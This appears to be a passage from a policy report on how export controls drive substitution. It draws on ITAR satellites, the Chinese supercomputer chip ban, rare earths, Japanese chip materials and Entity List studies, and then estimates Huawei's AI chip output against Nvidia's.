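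In 1995 and 1996 two Chinese launches failed, each destroying an American satellite. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more Chinese launches, so the Chinese launch company invited engineers from the American makers Loral and Hughes, among others, to review the second failure. No US officials took part. The reviewers disputed the Chinese findings and pointed to other possible faults. The Defense Department later concluded that they had very likely led China to the true cause. This worried the US government because the same knowledge can improve ballistic missiles. Mahon (2008) reports in *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations* that three American companies eventually agreed to pay $65 million in fines.

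*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), a CSIS commentary, notes that the companies' export licences covered information about the satellites but not about the rockets. The engineers had therefore gone beyond what the existing rules allowed, but several members of Congress blamed the rules for being too loose. In 1998 Congress passed a law returning all commercial communications satellites and related equipment to the Munitions List from March 1999. The law was passed before the Cox Report, from a congressional inquiry into technology transfers to China, came out in 1999, though some accounts attribute the change to that report.

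The State Department applied ITAR to controlled parts even when they were inside foreign products. *Statute Authorizes Satellite Export Control Reform* (2013), a note by the law firm Orrick, gives the example of a French-made satellite that needed an American licence because it contained one American transponder component. The MATCH Act would treat Dutch lithography machines in much the same way.

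### Alcatel's offer

Foreign satellite makers could escape the rule by leaving out American parts. The French maker Alcatel Space adopted this policy in 2002 and modified its Spacebus 4000 satellite. The European Space Agency and the French space agency paid part of the cost, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). (Alcatel's space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space.)

The main attraction of satellites without controlled American parts was a cheap launch. Satellites with those parts could not fly on Chinese rockets, and China's bid to launch one European satellite was up to 40% below those of Western competitors, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* (2009). On 12 April 2005 a Chinese rocket launched Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite, and Alcatel won two major Chinese contracts that year.

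Component makers followed. The European company EADS developed a satellite motor free of controlled parts, and two British firms advertised ITAR-free propulsion equipment. Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, cut its American purchases. Its vice president for engineering told Via Satellite that it did so because ITAR applied to any part that its maker had specially designed or modified. He added that he could not wait three months for a licence to import a connector when a whole set of satellite filters took ten to twelve months to make.

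### What American companies reported

In 2007 the US Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 274 American space companies and business units for the Air Force. The 202 that replied estimated that ITAR licensing had cost them $2.35 billion in sales over 2003–06 (*Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, 2007). This was only about 1% of the industry's revenue, but Hoffner puts it at 17% of foreign sales. The State Department had refused only about 1% of license applications, so most of the loss came from delay.

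The estimate could be too high, because companies that wanted looser rules had reason to blame ITAR for lost deals, or too low, because it leaves out contracts they never tried to win. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* estimates, from conversations with satellite executives, that American makers avoided three to six such contracts outside China between 1999 and the end of 2005.

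A much larger survey followed in 2012–13, with 3,780 respondents, of whom 995 had used the export-control system for space products or services. According to Nelson (2014), in *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive"*, 19.7% of the 995 said the rules had encouraged foreign organisations to offer ITAR-free products, and 22.5% said the rules had encouraged foreigners to design out American products or avoid buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) puts respondents' lost sales over 2009–12 at between $988 million and $2 billion.

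These answers show that the complaint was common, but they don't show that ITAR helped foreign rivals grow. Respondents chose from a list of eight effects, all harmful, and only one in five chose the one about ITAR-free products. Their foreign sales of space-related hardware and services rose from $4.6 billion in 2009 to $6.8 billion in 2012, while ITAR still applied.

Estimates of the total damage vary widely. The Space Review puts it at $2.5 billion to $6 billion for satellite makers from 1999 to 2005. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the companies affected, claims $21 billion and 9,000 jobs from 1999 to 2009. Forecast International's *Changing U.S. Export Laws Affect Satellite Production Going Forward* cautions that other factors may have contributed to these losses, since many European makers can now compete on price and technology.

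### Why the market shares differ

The fall from 63% to 41% is in the share of revenue from making satellites. The 2007 study also counted the communications satellites launched in each period, and those counts show smaller declines. Its revenue figures include 2006, which raises the last share to 42%.

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
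| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Those in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

The American share of all communications satellites starts high because American companies built most of the large constellations of the late 1990s, such as Iridium. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, require more money and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them a better guide to competitiveness. The American share of these fell by ten percentage points, but American companies still built most of them. The Space Review reports a steeper fall in the American share of commercial communications satellites, from 83% to 50%.

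Some accounts give a fall in American makers' market share from 75% to 25%. None of the series above ends near 25%, so the figure probably comes from a different count, perhaps of orders placed in particular years. Customers order so few of these satellites that a handful of contracts can change the result. In a year with 20 orders, American makers would have 75% of the market if they won 15 and 25% if they won five. Such a figure might be correct for its year but still be a poor guide to the trend.

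### Hoffner's rebuttal

Hoffner argues that ITAR-free satellites never pushed the United States out of the market. Studies that blame ITAR almost always use figures that end by 2008. By 2009 the American share of revenue was returning to its earlier level, and in 2013 it reached a record 69%, while satellites were still on the Munitions List. Hoffner accepts that the share might have been even higher without ITAR.

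This recovery is the best evidence against a lasting loss, but the revenue figures, which come from the Satellite Industry Association, include government satellites. The US government has strong reasons to buy American satellites whatever the export rules are, so a year of expensive military launches could raise the American share even if foreign customers stayed away.

The earlier figures are also misleading because makers book revenue in the year of launch. Launch comes 20 to 30 months after the order according to The Space Review, and often three years or more according to Hoffner. Customers had therefore ordered most of the satellites launched in 1996–98 before the move to the Commerce Department in 1996. This means the usual before-and-after comparison is largely between two sets of satellites sold under ITAR, though President George H. W. Bush had already moved some simpler satellites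 to the Commerce Department in 1992, according to Mahon.

The same delay means that Alcatel's ITAR-free satellites cannot explain much of the American decline. The first launched in April 2005, so they brought in almost no revenue during 2002–05. Alcatel's market share had already doubled between 1998 and 2004, from about 10%. If ITAR caused the decline, it must have mainly sent customers to other European satellites. There is some evidence of this. In 2003, the Arab operator Arabsat chose the European maker Astrium over Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium for one of its satellites.

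The telecoms crash of the early 2000s may also help explain the fall in the American share. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, Teledesic cancelled its planned constellation, and half a million American telecoms workers lost their jobs within two years. A crash lowers the American share only if American makers depended more than others on the customers who disappeared, and to some extent they did. In the table, the American share of launches falls by 19 percentage points with the constellations included and by 10 without them, so the end of the constellations may explain about half of the 19-point decline.

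Hoffner also thinks Europe and China would have built up their satellite industries anyway, for security and jobs. ITAR also covered satellites in the 1980s, and if it made Europe invest later, it is hard to see why it did not do so then. Even CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002), which blames the 1998 law for significant damage, lists exchange rates, new suppliers and European industrial policy among the other causes. The report warned that European makers could keep their gains permanently, as Airbus had in aircraft. The American share of 69% in 2013 suggests that they did not.

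### The American parts in the ITAR-free satellite

By 2013 Thales Alenia Space had dropped its ITAR-free line. That August it announced that American suppliers had been labelling controlled parts as commercial or dual-use since about 2000. The State Department blamed the suppliers, not Thales. One of them, Aeroflex of New York, had shipped 100 circuits customised for the Spacebus 4000 between 2001 and 2003, which were later launched into orbit from China. SpaceNews reports that Aeroflex agreed to pay an $8 million fine, half of it suspended to reflect what the company had already spent on improving compliance. Export Law Blog doubts that most of the Aeroflex parts in the case were designed for space, but accepts the charge for those programmed for the Spacebus 4000.

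The best-known ITAR-free satellite had therefore contained controlled American parts all along. Hoffner also goes too far in taking the end of the satellite line as evidence that ITAR-free satellites hardly mattered by 2014. According to SpaceNews, Thales officials had earlier in 2013 blamed the State Department for trying to bring every nut and bolt under ITAR, and had not cited a lack of buyers. The line seems to have ended because American law still applied to some of its parts, and a satellite without those parts might have continued to sell.

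Congress had already decided to loosen the rules. The defence act for 2013 let the president return commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's control, and the change took effect in 2014. But the act also banned exports of these satellites and related items to China (Wolf 2014, *Space Export Controls Update*). Customers who had wanted ITAR-free satellites because they wanted to use Chinese rockets gained nothing, so the reform did not test whether looser rules would have won them back.

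### What the controls changed

Foreign firms replaced American parts, and some became strong competitors. A European redesign of one star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing, replaced American components with French ones. By 2002, according to CSIS, European companies had taken the lead in travelling wave tubes, which amplify a satellite's signals. China developed its own communications satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to customers in Nigeria and Venezuela. The Space Review attributes those sales partly to fear of American export policy.

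The evidence does not show that the United States permanently lost its dominance, or that ITAR caused most of the temporary decline. Evidence that lost sales reduce research is also mixed. Companies in the 2007 survey raised research and development spending by 23% between 2003 and 2006. But American makers had not introduced a new basic satellite model since 1999, while European makers had introduced three in the previous five years.

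American officials approved nearly every licence application, and refusals to allied countries were at most a third of one percent of all applications, yet allied customers still looked elsewhere. If chip licences took months, the delay could drive buyers away in the same way, even if suppliers attached only mild conditions to the chips.

### How far the comparison with chips goes

Satellite customers who disliked ITAR could turn to established rivals of the American manufacturers. The Space Review lists three American and two European companies that dominated the market for geostationary satellites, along with smaller makers in Israel, Japan, Russia and China. By contrast, a cloud company that dislikes American terms for AI chips has little choice besides Huawei.

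Satellites are also easier to produce than advanced chips. In the mid-2000s a geostationary satellite typically cost $200–500 million, and the test facilities cost tens of millions more. Even so, more than a dozen countries had robust space programmes by 2002. Makers sold few satellites, and customers would pay extra for one without American parts. A chip factory, by contrast, must make huge numbers of nearly identical chips with few defects, and only ASML has managed to build the best lithography machines.

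American law also makes chips harder than satellites to free from control. A satellite maker could escape ITAR by leaving out controlled parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, an independent chip supplier would also need a factory without American tools. Thales did not manage even the easier task of keeping American parts out of its satellites.

The Chinese market, however, offers more support for replacing American chips than it did for replacing American satellite parts. Chinese operators placed more than six satellite orders with European and Israeli makers between 1999 and 2005, which The Space Review values at $1.5–3 billion in lost American business. Even the higher figure is only about $430 million a year, or 4% of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in 2004. By contrast, China provided about a quarter of American chipmakers' revenue in 2024, although the controls on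 AI chips affect only part of that trade. So few satellite orders could hardly pay for a new industry, whereas Chinese demand for chips could support domestic makers for years while their products are still inferior. The satellite case therefore probably overstates how quickly China could replace American chips and understates how much it would gain by doing so.

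## Other export controls and the substitutes that followed

Later export controls cut off, or threatened to cut off, buyers who had fewer alternatives than satellite operators did, so how those buyers responded is a better guide to what chip buyers might do.

### Processors for Chinese supercomputers

Until June 2016 the world's fastest supercomputer was Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that ran on Intel processors. Observers expected its operators to upgrade it with Intel's newer Xeon Phi chips, but in April 2015 the US government barred Intel from supplying four Chinese supercomputing centres. According to CIO's *China builds world’s fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips*, Washington claimed China was using Tianhe-2 for work on nuclear explosions, while Chinese critics suspected the US wanted to hold back their country's supercomputing.

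Fourteen months later another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It ran at 93 petaflops (93 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) on the standard test, about three times as fast as Tianhe-2, and all its 40,960 processors were Chinese designs. The timing does not fit the idea that the ban backfired. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, notes that an older chip from the same ShenWei series had powered a Chinese supercomputer since 2011. He thinks the ban probably did not affect TaihuLight's schedule, because the machine was already due to get the new ShenWei chip.

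Tianhe-2 is a better test because its operators lost the chips they were expecting. Feldman thinks the Intel upgrade would probably have brought it to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight was ready. Instead, the operators replaced the old Intel accelerators with the Chinese Matrix-2000. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) reports that this work was about a quarter complete that September. The ban delayed the machine, perhaps by two years, and left China with a second domestic processor.

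The ban also changed what China planned to build next. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps to compile the ranking, told the supercomputing conference SC16 (2016) that China invested heavily in research after the ban. In slides from that September, Dongarra (2016) described the new attitude as "Anything but from the US". He listed three Chinese development programmes and a plan for an exascale machine (one that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second) without American chips. China had not yet broken completely with American suppliers, since he put the American firm AMD, with a question mark, beside one of the three programmes.

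Ten years later China has such machines. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* describes TaihuLight's successor, which relies on an old generation of manufacturing. According to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), a newer machine in Shenzhen, LineShine, reached 2.198 exaflops in 2026, compared with 1.809 for the American El Capitan. His electricity figures imply that the two machines do about the same amount of computing per watt. On a second test, which depends more on moving data, LineShine reaches about 1% of its peak speed and El Capitan 0.6%, while TaihuLight reached only 0.3%.

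China therefore no longer needs Intel for its best supercomputers, but it may still need other foreign suppliers. LineShine's processors use an instruction set from the British company Arm and need high-bandwidth memory. Dongarra notes that the processors' manufacturer and production process are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese factory made them.

A supercomputer is also unusually easy to replace in this way. LineShine has about 45,000 processors, and a government can pay for that many even if each one is expensive and many come out of the factory defective. For AI work with 16-bit numbers, its theoretical peak of 11 exaflops equals that of only about 11,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A company that trains frontier AI systems needs many times that much computing power, at a price its competitors can't easily beat.

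### Rare earths for Japan

Before 2010 China mined more than 90% of the world's rare earths and supplied about 90% of Japan's. In 2010 it cut its worldwide export quota by about 40%. That September, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim, traders reported that shipments to Japan had stopped. The disruption lasted about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, and researchers still disagree about how much trade stopped.

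Japan's government set aside about ¥100 billion for recycling, mines abroad, and research on using less of the metals. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. Carmakers and magnet makers redesigned some of their products. By the end of the decade China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports had fallen to about 60%. Japan remained much more dependent on China for the heavy rare earths, which keep magnets working at high temperatures, because hardly anyone else could refine them.

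Some of this would have happened without the quarrel over the islands. The export quotas had already begun to raise prices everywhere, and Lynas was developing its mine. But prices later collapsed, bankrupting Molycorp, the main American producer, in 2015. Lynas survived with the help of its Japanese lenders, who eased the terms of their loan. Fear of another cut-off probably did more to keep Japan paying for new supplies once Chinese rare earths were cheap again than to start the search for them.

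### Chipmaking materials for South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea. Fluorinated polyimide is used in flexible screens. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints a chip's pattern, and Japan restricted the kind used in EUV machines. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans wafers. Japan supplied more than 90% of South Korea's imports of the first two and about 44% of its imports of hydrogen fluoride. Japan cited security reasons, but many Koreans saw the change as retaliation for court rulings that had ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

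Japan started to grant licences within weeks and no Korean chip factory had to close, but Samsung and SK Hynix immediately looked for other suppliers. Korean chemical companies already made hydrogen fluoride, though not all of it was pure enough for the most advanced chips. They expanded and improved their production with government support. Within two years, South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had fallen by more than four-fifths.

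EUV photoresist was harder to replace. Samsung bought some from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, which reduced the Japanese government's power over Samsung's supplies more than it reduced Samsung's need for Japanese expertise. The American firm DuPont also agreed to develop the material in South Korea. Most of South Korea's photoresist still came from Japan when Tokyo lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

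The control's effect is clearer here than in the supercomputer case. Korean governments had promoted domestic chipmaking materials for years with modest results, because chipmakers had little reason to risk a production line on an unfamiliar chemical. The control gave them a reason, although Japan mostly delayed shipments and refused few.

### Engines for Chinese airliners

China's C919 airliner entered service in May 2023 with engines from CFM International, a joint venture between the American company GE and the French company Safran. China has a large and growing aviation market, and in 2009 it set up a company to develop its own airliner engines, but its intended replacement for the CFM engine, the CJ-1000A, was still in testing in 2025.

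The United States has shown that it could use this dependence. It considered blocking the engines in 2020, and it suspended exports of engine technology for the C919 for about five weeks in 2025, during a dispute over rare earths. Airliner engines are hard to copy because their turbine blades must survive for thousands of hours in gas hotter than the blades' melting point. Manufacturers also have to satisfy safety regulators and keep fuel and repair costs low for airlines. China has had more success with engines for fighter aircraft, where an air force may accept a shorter working life and higher running costs.

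But this case does not show what China would have achieved under a ban. Foreign engines stayed on sale for almost the whole period, so the C919's maker had good reason to avoid an untried one. Under a ban, China might have flown a worse engine sooner, or had no engine for its airliner at all.

### Research after a ban on products

Four cases are too few to show how strongly export controls affect research in general, so economists have compared many Chinese companies affected by a control with similar companies that were not.

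The strongest evidence that controls stimulate research comes from a study of a US rule of June 2007. The rule required exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. A draft covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared companies that had imported products in any of the 59 controlled categories with companies that had imported only products in the 18 dropped ones.

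Compared with the second group, the affected companies imported 89.5% less of the controlled products from the United States by value. Their total imports of these products fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. Their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. The increase came mainly from private companies and lasted until at least 2013. China's patent office also granted more of their applications, which suggests they were not simply copying foreign inventions.

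Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded more narrowly, filing 361% more patent applications related to those products but not significantly more of other kinds. The percentage is so large because they had filed so few before. The increase was 0.07 applications per company a year, so 100 suppliers would have gone from about two related applications a year to about nine.

This study is well designed, but officials did not choose the 18 exempt products at random. They looked first at military usefulness, then at how much the United States exported, and then at whether other countries sold the same thing. When Liu and colleagues instead matched companies by size, growth and earlier research, the increase in patents remained but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The result for suppliers also relies on tax invoices from 2014 to identify who supplied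 whom in earlier years, so it may include companies that became suppliers only because their research had succeeded.

The affected companies also patented more in fields unrelated to the controlled products, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of broad adaptation. Some other influence might have made these companies more inventive, but that is less likely because their patenting had followed a similar trend to that of the unaffected companies before 2007. The affected companies' sales still fell by 3.4% relative to the others', so the extra research did not make up for the lost imports, at least at first.

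Research on China's rare earth exports has found a similar pattern. A 2025 study by Alfaro and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that China's 2010 export cuts led to new supplies and more innovation worldwide in industries that used a lot of the metals. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) adds that these industries exported more from countries other than China.

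### What happens to companies on the Entity List

Suppliers need a licence to sell American goods or technology to foreign organisations on the US Entity List, and officials usually refuse to grant one. Studies of companies on the list have reached conflicting results.

In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found 182 of the companies in patent records. They compared those that joined the list between 2013 and 2019 with other Chinese companies in the same industries with similar patenting histories. After joining the list, the blacklisted companies applied for 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for how often later patents cited them.

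The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, and some estimates suggest that other companies patented more. This suggests that the list did much of its damage by separating Chinese researchers from American ones, which refusing to sell a chip would not do by itself. The decline was smaller among the most inventive tenth of companies in each industry, and in industries where China was already close to American technology.

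Blacklisted companies might also patent less because they have fewer foreign customers or want to keep their work secret. Cao and colleagues did find a marked fall in these companies' international applications. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) similarly attributes a wider fall in Chinese companies' overseas patents to a shrinking American market that gave them less reason to innovate. It also finds that American applicants filed 12% to 40% fewer patents in China in the restricted fields than in others. That could slow the spread of American ideas to Chinese engineers but also leave Chinese companies with fewer foreign patents to work around.

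Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, measured research spending instead. They studied manufacturing and information-technology companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022, and matched each blacklisted company with a similar one. The blacklisted companies did not significantly change their R&D spending. Their total assets fell by about 6% in the year they were blacklisted, and their government subsidies rose by about 23%.

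This may explain why some earlier studies found that the Entity List encouraged research. Those studies measured R&D as a share of a company's assets. If a company with assets of 1,000 spends 100 on R&D, the share is 10%. If its assets then fall by 6% to 940 and its spending stays the same, the share rises to 10.6%.

Hayakawa and Yang could follow companies for only about a year after they joined the list, and the fall in assets was not significant under a second statistical method. Their sample excludes Huawei, which is not publicly traded. They report separately that Huawei's R&D spending rose from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019, when it joined the list, to 161.5 billion in 2022. This 23% increase over three years, often cited as a response to American pressure, was smaller than the 70% increase between 2015 and 2018, before Huawei was on the list.

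Over a longer period, the financial damage looks much greater. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare 149 blacklisted Chinese companies with unlisted ones. After being blacklisted, companies had on average 58% less revenue, 33% fewer employees and 36% fewer assets than they would otherwise have had. Their solvency, or ability to pay their debts, did not change significantly.

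That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the study covers only companies with at least three years of accounts after they were added to the list. It would miss companies that failed quickly, stopped publishing accounts or moved their business to a new firm with a different name, so it may overstate or understate the damage. The 149 companies are also only about an eighth of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list. Still, a fall in revenue of this size makes it unlikely that blacklisted companies simply found other suppliers and carried on.

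### Research by the companies that lose sales

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* studied 30 large chip companies, all from the United States or allied countries, and found no sign of the drop in suppliers' own research that critics also expect controls to cause. In the two years after the American controls of October 2022, affected companies spent 68% more on R&D than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more. After the United States added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, both groups raised their spending by about 30%.

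The controls did not cause the extra research. They came just as demand for AI chips and chipmaking tools was rising fast, so the companies they affected were also the ones gaining the most new business. The figures show only that a strong market can hide the loss of Chinese customers. CSIS mentions broader research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which covered American controls in all industries since 1997 and found that suppliers lost profits and jobs.

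### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different controls and measured different things. The 2007 rule deprived companies of particular goods but left them free to buy everything else and to work with foreign partners. Being on the Entity List affects almost all of a company's dealings with American suppliers and may also deter customers and lenders. A company would plausibly do more research under the 2007 rule and shrink if it were put on the Entity List.

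Liu and colleagues followed companies for six years after the rule, while Hayakawa and Yang could observe little more than the first year. This difference also matters because a new design may take several years to produce a patent and longer to produce something a customer will buy. Patents are a poor measure of substitution, since even many patents do not show that a factory can make the product at an acceptable cost.

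A ban can also hurt one Chinese company and help another. If a blacklisted phone maker can no longer buy an American component, it may sell fewer phones while a Chinese component maker gains its first large customer. Researchers who studied only the phone maker would miss the supplier's gain. Liu and colleagues found such gains among suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that restricted technologies draw on, and a decline in the fields that build on those technologies. A government that wants to know whether its controls are creating competitors should therefore look beyond the companies it has blacklisted.

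Trade statistics show another kind of substitution, in which a buyer finds a new foreign supplier. Other countries' sales of chipmaking equipment to China jumped, mostly after the American controls of October 2022 and November 2023. Bonnet and colleagues associate the first controls with a 28% increase and the second with a 74% increase. The effect was small at first and became strong after about eight months. Bonnet and colleagues found no significant fall in American equipment exports to China.

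Chinese factories used foreign machines to replace foreign chips. This may make China less dependent on TSMC in the long run, but for now it makes China more dependent on ASML and Tokyo Electron. Bonnet and colleagues also report that China's share of the world's chip production rose sharply during 2023. They think the rise came mainly from factories that Beijing had been planning and funding for years, so it is not evidence that the controls caused the growth.

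### When buyers find substitutes

Governments paid for substitutes in all four cases, so state money cannot explain why some attempts succeeded and others did not. The alternatives available when the control began and the technical gap that remained explain more of the difference. State money seems to matter most after a crisis, when it can keep an expensive new supplier in business.

| Product | Alternative at the start | Technical gap | Result |
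|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer processors | Chinese designs in use since 2011 | Moderate | Chinese replacement under installation within two and a half years |
| Rare earths | Mines under development outside China | Small for mining, large for refining heavy rare earths | Chinese share of Japan's imports down from about 90% to 60% in a decade |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Korean producers | Small | Imports from Japan down by more than four-fifths in two years |
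| EUV photoresist | Few producers outside Japan | Large | Japan still the main source in 2023 |
| Airliner engines | A few Western makers | Very large | China still dependent in 2025 |

The ratings of the technical gap are rough judgements, but the World Bank results support the general pattern, since Chinese companies lost less in industries where China was already close to American technology. A large home market helps once a product works. Korean makers of hydrogen fluoride, for example, had two of the world's largest chipmakers nearby. But China's huge demand for aircraft did not produce an airliner engine within 15 years.

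Unpredictable controls encourage substitution even if suppliers rarely refuse a sale. South Korea kept receiving Japanese materials but still replaced some of them. The 2007 American rule formally covered only military uses, but many exporters also gave up civilian sales because they could not tell which Chinese customers had ties to the armed forces. Hayakawa and Yang found that blacklisted companies stockpiled more if officials judged their applications case by case, and received more subsidies if they expected a refusal. A broad control also makes substitutes more profitable, since every company it affects becomes a possible customer for the same domestic supplier.

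By these standards, China should find it easier to replace American AI processors than the machines and memory needed to make them in large numbers. It already designs processors, has customers for them and has good reason to fear new restrictions. EUV lithography is more like the airliner engine, because the technical gap is very large and there are no suppliers outside the Netherlands. But China could buy foreign engines almost the whole time and has never been able to buy an EUV machine, so it has had a much stronger reason to build its own EUV machines.

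## How much AI computing lies beyond the suppliers' control, and how fast it is growing

The suppliers keep some leverage over China as long as its companies want new foreign chips, but they have none over chips that China can make entirely by itself. The number of such chips depends on the production step where China has the least capacity of its own, so a count of Huawei's processors is little help in estimating it unless we also know where their memory came from and which machines printed them. Even a small independent supply becomes more useful as training methods improve.

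### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output from how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei can obtain, because Huawei has a greater shortage of HBM than of processors. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips.

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
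| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI then weights each chip by its rated speed relative to an H100. By this measure, Huawei's chips equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. Given Epoch AI's error ranges, the figure could be as high as 6%. The gap is probably wider in practice than on paper because Huawei's software is less mature.

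Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it this year. With only Chinese HBM, most of it from the memory maker CXMT, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Nvidia has more usable HBM and gets more computing power from each gigabyte, and these two advantages multiply to produce the gap.

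2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory makers catch up quickly in this forecast, but Huawei loses much of the benefit because Nvidia's chips improve faster than its own.

The 1% figure leaves out chips with ordinary memory, which China can also make. Each Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, so the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM add up to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or just over 2% of Nvidia's output. This total is probably a better measure of what Huawei could make this year without imported memory. But the 950PR moves data slowly, and Huawei designed it mainly to process the text that a user gives to a model.

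The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate of how many processors China could make if memory were not a constraint. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call this conservative. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips in 2026 with enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With Chinese HBM alone, they expected 250,000 to 300,000, close to Epoch AI's later figure. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but half of Huawei's chips this year use it.

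The two estimates are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that HBM is the most valuable thing the suppliers now withhold from Huawei, and that Huawei's output could rise several-fold if South Korean controls failed or CXMT expanded faster than analysts expect.

Other analysts get similar results. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimates Huawei's compute at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on assumptions that he considers very generous to Huawei. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much compute as the United States in 2026. The agreement between McGuire and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because both draw on SemiAnalysis and Huawei's published plans, and McGuire wants to keep the export controls.

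### Slower chips until at least 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation fits about 224 million. Huawei has to make up the difference with larger chips or more pieces of silicon in each package, and both increase the risk of defects.

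Huawei has brought the launch of its Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). McGuire had expected the 960 in the last quarter of that year. An earlier launch narrows the gap between Huawei's best chips and its competitors', but it does not give Huawei the memory it needs to make more chips.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of processor circuits on top of each other, which it calls LogicFolding. Most of the equipment for bonding the layers is outside export controls, so this is a possible way around the lack of EUV machines. But large AI chips are hard to stack. Suppose 70% of phone processors with an area of 137 square millimetres come out of the factory working. At the same density of defects, the fraction of 800-square-millimetre AI processors that work is

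0.7^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%.

If two of these were bonded without being tested first, both would work less than 2% of the time. Huawei is starting by stacking phone chips and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack denser circuits two years earlier.

By 2030, memory may no longer limit Huawei's output of AI chips. In an optimistic case from Epoch AI, China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The share would be smaller if Nvidia kept growing after 2028. Still, in Clayton and colleagues' model, a tenth of the market can be enough to shield smaller economies from pressure. China could begin to offer that protection around 2030 if everything went well and it were willing to export.

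### Who makes the machines

Tom's Hardware notes that all of China's advanced processors come from factories that use ASML's machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* says the same of the 7-nanometre chips that people often cite as proof of Chinese independence. So even the chips with Chinese memory are independent only as long as China can keep these machines running and does not need many more.

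China has begun to make immersion DUV machines. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has delivered its first five to chip factories for testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). It plans to make about 20 in 2027, according to the source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, who adds that the machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries by Chinese suppliers have delayed production, according to the Ukrainian business site bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*.

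ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. If it made 20 of its own a year, it would need nine years to match those imports, even if its machines were as good as Dutch ones. But its output could grow quickly after 2027, and slower machines are much better than none if the MATCH Act cuts off new supplies.

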